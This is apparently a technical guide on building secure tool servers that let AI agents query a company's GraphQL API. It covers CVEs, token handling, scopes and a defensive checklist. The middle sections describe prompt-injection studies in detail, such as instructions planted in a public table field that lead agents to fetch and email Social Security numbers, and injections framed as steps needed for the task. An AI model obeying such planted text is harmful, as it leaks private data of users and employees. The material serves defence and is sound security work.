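Lockdown mode depends on its own authorization queries, which the server uses to check whether each author may change the code. In 2026, Aikido, a security company, reported that flaws in these checks could let a malicious user's text through. GitHub fixed the flaws in version 1.0.3.

NVD's *CVE-2026-48529* describes another flaw, which affected versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2. When several people used one server over HTTP in lockdown mode, the server created a single cache with the first user's GraphQL client and used that client for everyone. This is the same mistake described earlier for shared data loaders, but in a server built for agents.

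An ordinary authorization bug caused one server's defence against prompt injection to fail. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could judge an outsider's text by what the first user could see and wrongly pass it to another user's agent. If the first user's token expired, the check failed for everybody until someone restarted the server. The bug's severity score was a moderate 6 out of 10.

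### How often the attacks work

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested planted text against a system with working access control. The system's database had a public table of employees and a private one with their Social Security numbers. An agent that wrote SQL could reach the private table only when the person asking had permission. Otherwise, the agent couldn't tell that the table existed.

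The attacker had no such permission, so they put instructions in the department field of the public table and waited for a privileged colleague to ask a harmless question, such as which department Mark worked in. In a successful attack, the SQL agent read the instructions and fetched the numbers, and a second agent emailed them to the attacker.

The table gives the average number of questions per successful leak, as a range over three database sizes:

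| Model | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker doesn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in the smallest database, no leaks in the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

Keeping the schema secret helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in 3,000 runs, but when Naik and colleagues removed the email agent and changed the instructions to copy the numbers into the public table, it leaked about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 to 500 on the larger ones. It also leaked when it coordinated the work and GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, wrote the SQL. GPT-4.1 mini rephrased the planted instructions, so Claude no longer received the suspicious wording.

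A low rate can still matter in a busy company. If a leak occurs once in `E` questions on average, then:

```text
chance of at least one leak in n questions = 1 - (1 - 1/E)^n
```

With `E` at 500, a hundred people asking one question a day have a 63% chance of causing a leak within five days. This assumes that each person has access to the private data and that every question exposes the agent to the planted text, so most companies would take longer to reach that chance.

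These models date from 2025, and some newer ones resist much better. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call after reading planted text. The average rate was 18.9% for 15 flagship models and 60.3% for 12 cheaper ones, which companies are more likely to use for large volumes of work. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The attempts took place in a test environment, and a check outside the model could still have refused them.

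When the planted text presented the unauthorized action as a step needed to finish the user's task, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28.3% to 100% and Mistral Large's from 2.7% to 45.9%. A company that tests its agent only with crude instructions will therefore underestimate the risk.

Mellafe Zuvic also examined the public code of LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit, three widely used toolkits for building agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorized before running it. For `updateEmployee`, such a toolkit would check that the agent has the tool and perhaps that the identifier is a string, but the API would have to check whether the agent may change that employee's record.

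A model's tendency to withhold sensitive data is a poor substitute for authorization checks. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested planted text on a simulated banking agent. Requests for only the password failed on every model but one. Requests for other personal data, without the password, succeeded 93% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking for the account balance or home address along with the password made the request much more likely to succeed.

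Wang and colleagues tested data agents with planted text that falsely claimed the user had wider access. This attack worked in 24% to 56% of tests on the open-source agents and in none on the two commercial agents, Databricks and BigQuery. But both commercial agents relied on planted documents when calculating figures, and gave the attacker's preferred answer in 80% to 88% of those tests.

### Is an agent just another client?

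A programmer in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* didn't see what was new about the GitHub demonstration. The programmer argued that anyone who gives an agent a credential should assume the agent can do everything the credential allows, so the user should have issued a token limited to one repository. Supabase similarly likened an uncontrolled agent to "an unvetted API client" with full production credentials.

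Unchecked paths need the same fix whether the query comes from an agent, an app or an attacker, because the same rule is missing. Excess authority mostly doesn't need a new fix either. GitHub already requires both an app and its user to have a permission, and companies can apply that rule to agents.

A token limited to one repository would also have prevented the GitHub leak. But that token wouldn't suit a maintainer who wants an agent to read public bug reports and fix the private code they concern. For that task, the agent has to read both untrusted text and private data, and publish a reply.

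Prompt injection distinguishes AI agents from other clients. A sentence in a support ticket can change which requests an agent sends simply because the agent reads it. An ordinary app's code determines its requests, so the same sentence wouldn't change them unless the app had a bug. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that confused deputies are not specific to AI but considers language models particularly susceptible, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

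Cross-site request forgery, described earlier, is the closest older problem because it also sends unwanted requests with a user's valid credentials. Websites can defend against it by requiring requests to include a secret value that only their own pages contain. An agent can't supply a similar marker, because Ana's request and the supplier's sentence both reach the model as text, and the calls that follow from either one carry the same token.

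The authorization formula used so far evaluates each action separately. Ana may read her salary and may post a comment. The leak happens when the agent does both after reading the supplier's document, so a rule to prevent it has to depend on what the agent has already read and who will see what it writes. Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session is a simple rule of this kind. Computer scientists designed similar rules for military systems in the 1970s to stop programs from copying secret data into less secret files.

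Such rules also block legitimate work. If Ana asks her agent to read the supplier's question, look up the launch date in a private Atlas document and post the answer, the agent makes the same sequence of calls as in an attack. To distinguish the two, the server would need evidence that Ana had approved sharing the date with the supplier, and her permission to read it isn't enough.

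## How to build a tool server that lets agents query

MCP's authorization specification, last revised on July 28, 2026, covers the connection between an agent's application and a tool server. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets an application get a limited token for a user's account without learning the password. An authorization server checks who Ana is and issues a token. Her agent's application sends the token with every request, and the tool server verifies it before running a tool.

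The specification covers how to identify the caller and the server a token is meant for. When an application requests a token, it must name the tool server it intends to call, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other service. The July revision also tightened the rules for applications that use several authorization servers. They must keep separate credentials for each one and never reuse them elsewhere, according to the changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2026).

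The MCP specification leaves developers to control access to individual objects and fields. It explains how a server can ask for a scope, but not which employees' records that scope covers, so a tool server could meet every requirement and still give Ana's agent Ben's salary. Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment rather than follow the authorization specification, so whoever sets up the server decides whose rights it has.

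### Which token reaches the API

Suppose Ana's agent calls a tool that reads salaries. The tool server has verified her token and now has to call the company directory. It could forward the same token, use one service token for all users, or get a new token for Ana.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server from forwarding Ana's token to the API and requires it to use a separate token from the API's own authorization server. Ana's token names the tool server as its audience, so a directory that checks audiences will reject it. If the developers turn that check off to make the queries work, the directory will also accept tokens meant for other services. Someone who steals Ana's token for the company's lunch-ordering app could then use it to read her salary. Forwarding also gives the directory every permission in the token, even when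 a tool needs only names.

A shared service token causes the same problem as a shared database account. The directory can't distinguish Ana's requests from Ben's, so it must either return every salary or return none. The developers could move the rule into the tool server, which has Ana's identity, but like a gateway, it usually lacks the records needed to apply the rule.

In token exchange, the tool server sends Ana's token to the authorization server and receives a new one for the directory. The new token identifies both Ana and her agent and includes only the scopes the tool needs, so the directory's checks work as intended.

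Apollo MCP Server, which turns GraphQL operations into tools, forwards the user's token to the API by default. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* acknowledges that MCP forbids this, but explains that many companies' APIs need the user's identity for their own checks and that MCP gives little guidance on how to supply it. Apollo plans to add token exchange or a separate login for the API.

Until then, operators have to choose whether to leave token forwarding on. *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10* (Lawrence, 2026), Apollo's audit of its own server, recommends turning it off if the API doesn't make decisions per user or if a narrow service credential is enough. Otherwise, the audit suggests leaving it on, with short-lived tokens and an audience check in the API. Forwarding should stay on for the directory, which can't apply most of its rules without Ana's identity. The directory's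 authorization server would have to issue tokens that name both the tool server and the directory as audiences.

An operator who turns token forwarding off should also check the list of headers that the server copies to the API. If `authorization` is on that list, the server still sends the token.

### Three designs for the same task

Suppose Ana asks her agent who manages the people who wrote the Atlas documents. She is allowed to read two of the documents, one by Chloe and one by Ben, and to see everyone's name.

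With fixed-operation tools, the developers might have written these two queries, assuming the directory's types now have an `id` field:

```graphql
query ProjectDocuments($project: ID!) {
  project(id: $project) {
    documents { title author { id name } }
  }
}

query EmployeeManager($employee: ID!) {
  employee(id: $employee) { manager { name } }
}
```

The agent calls `ProjectDocuments` once and `EmployeeManager` once for each author, which makes three calls. With an open query tool, it can read the schema and then write one query:

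```graphql
query {
  project(id: "p7") {
    documents { title author { name manager { name } } }
  }
}
```

An open query tool can run over the full schema or a reduced one. Suppose the reduced schema leaves out `salary`, the `minSalary` filter, `Employee.projects` and all mutations:

| | Fixed-operation tools | Open queries, reduced schema | Open queries, full schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable data | Titles and names, for any identifier the agent supplies | Names, emails and documents, but no salaries | Everything in the directory |
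| Where the decision about fields is made | Review of each operation, then the API | Review of the schema, then the API | The API alone |
| Where the decision about records is made | The API | The API | The API |
| What the agent can no longer do | Choose fields or relationships | Select or filter by salary, go from a person to their projects, or change data | Nothing |
| Maintenance | Write an operation for each new kind of question | Decide whether to include each new field | Little in the tool server, but every new field needs a complete check in the API |

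The API still has to check the identifiers that an agent supplies to a fixed operation. Developers can reduce the number of identifiers the agent chooses by starting operations from `me`. Apollo also lets them fix a variable's value so that the agent can't change it.

Removing one field from the schema can eliminate many paths. The full directory has eight paths that reach a document in three steps or fewer. Without `Employee.projects`, only one path of any length remains, from the `project` field directly to its documents. The agent can no longer reach Borealis through Ben, but it also can't tell Ana which projects she is on.

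The API must enforce the reduced schema. Apollo GraphQL's *Best Practices* recommends contract variants, which are subsets of a schema for particular clients. But according to the company's *Define MCP Tools*, its open query tool, `execute`, doesn't check a query's fields against the schema loaded in the tool server and relies on the API to do so. If developers load the reduced schema into the tool server but connect it to the full API, the agent won't see a removed field such as `salary`, but a query that names it will still reach that field's resolver.

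Lawrence says the opposite, that the server validates these queries against the schema before running them. A developer can check which account is right by sending a query for a removed field.

Fixed operations stay approved only if nobody can change them without review. Apollo's server can load operations from a shared online collection, and it applies edits within about a minute without requiring approval. Anyone who can edit the collection could add `salary` to an existing tool. If the collection grows beyond 100 operations, the server stops checking it for changes, so a later correction might not reach the server.

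### The case for open queries

An open query tool can answer questions that nobody foresaw. The directory has 82 paths of up to three steps that lead to a record, and a question can combine several of them, so developers can't write a tool for every combination. They will write tools for the common questions, and Ana's agent won't be able to answer the others, even when she is allowed to see all the data.

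Open queries can also save many calls. For Ana's question, the two fixed tools need one call for the documents and one for each author:

| Authors | Calls with the fixed tools | Calls with an open query |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 40 | 41 | 1 |

The agent may need another call or two to read the schema. The developers could also write a fixed operation that answers this exact question in one call, but only after someone had asked for it.

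A fixed operation also sometimes returns more than the task needs. If Ana wants only the titles of the Atlas documents, `ProjectDocuments` still sends the authors' names and identifiers to the model. An agent that writes its own query can leave them out, although agents given vague requests tend to fetch too much.

LottieFiles, which makes animation tools, ships a server with an open design. According to LottieFiles' *Tools and Workflow*, the server has four tools. Only one reaches the live API, and the others search a stored copy of the schema. The open design keeps the list of tools short, while a server with fixed operations needs more tools to cover more questions.

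The main argument against open queries is that nobody can review them beforehand, so an agent can take advantage of any check the API is missing. Soormally makes this argument in *Safelist GraphQL Operations for AI Agents*, which recommends fixed operations in production. Soormally works for WunderGraph, whose Cosmo Router is a GraphQL gateway with a built-in tool server. The article gives no measurements of either design. WunderGraph's *MCP Gateway* says that an unnamed financial company cut its security review effort by 95%, but it doesn't explain how the reduction was measured, so the figure is weak evidence.

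Soormally also answers the objection that fixed operations take too much work to maintain. A new field in the schema doesn't break existing operations, and agents can't reach it until a developer adds it to an operation. If a change does break an operation, the router logs an error and skips that operation while the rest keep working. This answer doesn't address the work of writing new operations.

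The two designs can also work together. Soormally suggests letting agents write open queries during development and saving the useful ones as files for review. Production agents then run only the reviewed queries. These agents could still read the schema, so one could tell Ana that the data exists but no tool returns it.

In the directory, fixed operations make sense for salaries and anything that changes data. An open query tool over the reduced schema could handle names and documents once the developers have tested the document checks. An open tool over the full schema is hard to justify unless the company would give outside programmers the same access.

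### Working out a tool's scopes from its fields

The tool server can refuse a call before it reaches the API if the token lacks the necessary scopes. A tool's scopes should depend on the fields its query selects. According to WunderGraph's *Scope Enforcement*, Cosmo Router calculates them from the `@requiresScopes` directives in the schema. Suppose the directory has these:

```graphql
type Employee {
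  salary: Int
    @requiresScopes(scopes: [["hr:read"], ["admin"]])
}

type Project {
  documents: [Document]
    @requiresScopes(scopes: [["docs:read"], ["admin"]])
}
```

Each inner list is one acceptable set of scopes, so a token can read salaries with `hr:read` or `admin`. A tool that returns both salaries and documents must satisfy both fields, which gives four combinations:

| | For the salary | For the documents | The token needs |
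|---|---|---|---|
| A | `hr:read` | `docs:read` | `hr:read` and `docs:read` |
| B | `hr:read` | `admin` | `hr:read` and `admin` |
| C | `admin` | `docs:read` | `admin` and `docs:read` |
| D | `admin` | `admin` | `admin` |

Any token that satisfies B or C contains `admin`, so it also satisfies D. B and C are therefore redundant:

```text
(hr:read and docs:read) or admin
```

Soormally's *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema* works through a similar example and keeps all four combinations. Keeping the redundant ones doesn't change whether a request is allowed, but the list grows quickly. Ten fields with two options each produce 1,024 combinations. If each field accepted its own scope or `admin`, removing the redundant combinations would leave two. WunderGraph has a setting called `max_scope_combinations`.

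When a token falls short, the router tells the application which scopes to request. It picks the combination with the fewest missing scopes, or the earliest in the list if several tie. This can have a bad result:

| Data scopes in the token | Missing from A | From B | From C | From D | The router requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `docs:read` | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | `hr:read` and `docs:read` |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | `admin` |

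An agent with no data scopes is told to request `admin`, because that is only one missing scope instead of two, and the comparison ignores how powerful each scope is. The company can prevent this by leaving `admin` out of the directives for fields that agents read, or by configuring the authorization server never to grant `admin` to an agent.

The router can calculate the scopes for fixed operations at startup, because their text doesn't change. An open query tool could receive a request for names in one call and for salaries in the next, so the router has to parse each query and calculate its scopes before running it.

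According to Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server*, developers list the required scopes by tool name, with one entry for all `execute` queries. The server doesn't calculate scopes from the fields in a query. If developers require `hr:read` for `execute`, an agent needs that scope even to look up a name. Otherwise, an agent without it can request salaries, and the API has to reject the request.

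If WunderGraph's router can't parse a query, it skips the scope check and passes the query to the GraphQL engine, which should reject it. This is safe if both components interpret every query the same way, but earlier flaws came from components that interpreted queries differently. The engine should therefore enforce the same directives itself, as Soormally reports it does for ordinary clients.

Even if Ana's agent has `hr:read`, the API still has to return only her own salary.

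### Requesting more scopes during a session

An agent can start with few scopes and request others when it needs them. MCP calls this step-up authorization:

1. Ana's agent has `docs:read` and calls a tool that also returns her salary.
2. The tool server refuses with status 403 and lists the scopes the call needs, `hr:read` and `docs:read`.
3. The application adds these to the scopes it already requested and asks the authorization server for a new token.
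4. The authorization server asks Ana or applies a policy, then issues the token.
5. The application tries the call again.

The specification advises servers to list all the missing scopes at once, so that Ana doesn't have to approve them one at a time. Applications should also give up after a few attempts.

Early software handled the third step badly. Soormally found that the MCP library for TypeScript replaced the old scopes instead of adding to them. An agent that gained permission to write lost permission to read, and when it requested read permission again, it lost permission to write. The browser kept opening new login windows. Under the July revision, the application is responsible for combining the scopes.

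In April 2026, most applications, including Claude Code, still couldn't request more scopes after a refusal, according to WunderGraph. One workaround it offers is to request every scope at the start, which gives the agent more authority than most of its tasks need.

Adding scopes to a token also creates a risk. After Ana asks about her salary, the agent's token keeps `hr:read` for later tasks. If the agent then reads the supplier's document with the planted instruction, it can fetch her salary without requesting the scope again. Short-lived tokens and a new session for each task help. If the authorization server grants scopes without asking Ana, planted text can trigger the upgrade as easily as she can.

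### Read-only modes and confirmation

Apollo's server has three settings for mutations, according to Apollo GraphQL's *Config File Reference*. With `none`, the default, agents can't run any. With `explicit`, they can run mutations from the stored operations, and with `all`, they can also write their own and run them through `execute`.

These settings depend on whether a request is declared as a query or a mutation, so they can't detect a query that changes data, such as the one that could delete projects on GitLab. A database account without write permission would block the change itself, so a read-only tool server should have its own route to the data that uses such an account.

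When a task changes data, someone should confirm the change. Apollo warns that `explicit` means only that the mutation is in the configured source, not that anyone has approved it. The server also labels tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are hints, and the application decides whether to ask the user.

Step-up authorization doesn't ensure that a person confirms an action either. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent calling a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the token is valid and the call goes ahead. MCP has no standard way for the server to require that a person confirm the call first.

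The company therefore has to build the confirmation into the application or the API. Before the agent posts a comment on an Atlas document, Ana should see the exact text and who will be able to read it. If the comment would show her salary to a supplier, she can refuse. The server should accept her approval only for that text and that document, or the agent could change them afterwards. Asking only about actions like this, not about every read, makes users less likely to choose "Always Allow".

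### Limits on rows and cost

A limit on the length of each list doesn't limit the whole reply. If every list can hold 50 records, three nested lists can return:

```text
50 x 50 x 50 = 125,000 records at the deepest level
```

The API can multiply a query's list limits before running it and refuse the query if the total is too high. It can also count records as it loads them and stop at, say, 200 per call. The first method protects the database from heavy queries but rejects some that would have returned very little. The second is more accurate, but the server has already done part of the work by the time it stops a query.

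The company also needs to limit the total number of records an agent can retrieve across calls. At 200 records per call and ten calls a minute, an agent could copy a directory of 5,000 employees in two and a half minutes.

If the server cuts a list short, it has to indicate this in the reply. Otherwise, an agent that receives records for 200 of the company's 340 engineers will report that the company has 200.

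Apollo leaves these limits to the API. Its tool server has a rate limit, but only requests that fail authentication count towards it, so it doesn't slow down an agent with a valid token.

### Logs that record fields and objects

The name of an open query tool doesn't show what the agent read, and the text of its query shows the fields but not always the records. A useful log entry contains both:

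```json
{
  "request": "r-481",
  "user": "ana",
  "agent": "assistant-3",
  "tool": "execute",
  "returned": ["Employee/ana.salary", "Document/d1.title"],
  "withheld": ["Employee/ben.salary"]
}
```

The API has to write the last two lines because it loads the records. The tool server can add the user, the agent and the tool, with a shared request number to connect its information to the API's. The entry should also list any fields the query filtered or sorted by. Otherwise, the log won't show when an agent works out a salary by trying thresholds.

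The log shouldn't contain the values themselves. Lawrence warns that Apollo's traces, which are detailed records of each request, include the arguments, the query and the reply unless operators remove them. If they don't, anyone who can read the traces could read the result of a salary query.

### What current servers ship

Companies should compare these products by their documentation. When Chu announced authorization for Apollo's server in August 2025, the list of features included "No token passthrough", but the current documentation describes forwarding as the default. The table compares Apollo's settings with those in WunderGraph's *Configuration* and its other documentation:

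| | Apollo MCP Server | WunderGraph Cosmo Router |
|---|---|---|
| Open query tool | Off by default | Off by default |
| Tools for reading the schema | Off by default | Off by default |
| Stored mutations | Hidden by default | Available by default |
| Mutations the agent writes | Refused unless the setting is `all` | Accepted by the open query tool |
| Check of stored operations against the schema | Left to the API | When the router loads them |
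| Scopes for a fixed tool | A list that developers maintain by hand | Calculated from the schema |
| Scopes for an open query | One requirement for all queries | Calculated for each query |

Apollo has the safer default for changing data, and WunderGraph has more precise scope checks. If a tool's name is misspelled in Apollo's list, Apollo gives no warning and applies only the server's general requirement to that tool. The same happens if a tool is renamed and the list isn't updated.

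Apollo also lets operators name a header that exempts a request from token validation, for APIs that use another kind of credential. The tool server doesn't check the header's value. If the API doesn't check it either, anyone who sends the header can call the tools. Even if the API does check it, anyone who sends the header can still get the list of tools, because requests for the list never reach the API.

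Salesforce runs each tool call with the permissions of the user who connected the agent. According to its *Security Best Practices*, these permissions include object and field access and record-sharing rules, and there are no service accounts. This avoids the problem of a shared token but doesn't limit the agent to the access its task needs.

GitLab builds its GraphQL tools from stored operations. According to its *MCP GraphQL Integration*, GitLab validates these operations against the schema at build time, so an operation with a missing field fails before release.

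Support for the July revision varies. Cosmo Router uses it by default, while Apollo's server advertises only versions up to November 2025.

### Checklist

The order matters because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, a reduced schema does little for Ana's colleagues if the API can't identify the caller.

| | Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check every object and field in the API, including those used in filters, sorting and totals | An ordinary question returns Borealis titles through Ben, or reveals Chloe's salary through `minSalary` |
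| 2 | Accept only tokens issued for this tool server | A token stolen from another app opens the directory |
| 3 | Call the API with a separate token that names the user and the agent | A shared account lets everyone's agent read every salary |
| 4 | Start with fixed operations, from `me` where possible | The agent follows a path that no developer has reviewed |
| 5 | If agents need open queries, have the API enforce a reduced schema, and test it by requesting a removed field | `salary` is missing from the schema the agent reads but still works in a query |
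| 6 | Calculate scopes from the fields, for each query if the tool is open, and never offer `admin` to agents | An agent that needs two narrow permissions receives an administrator's |
| 7 | Give read-only tools a database account that can't write | A request labelled as a query deletes a project |
| 8 | Have the user confirm each change, with the exact values and who will see them | Planted text makes the agent post Ana's salary where a supplier can read it |
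| 9 | Limit records per call and per user, and mark incomplete replies | An agent copies the whole directory, or reports part of a list as all of it |
| 10 | Log the user, agent, fields and records, but not the values | Nobody can tell what a misled agent read, or the log itself leaks salaries |
| 11 | Compare the live tools and their scopes with the approved versions after every change | Someone adds `salary` to an approved tool, or a renamed tool loses its scope requirement |
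| 12 | Run the access tests through the tool server, with at least two users in turn | A shared cache gives one user's agent the results of another user's permissions |
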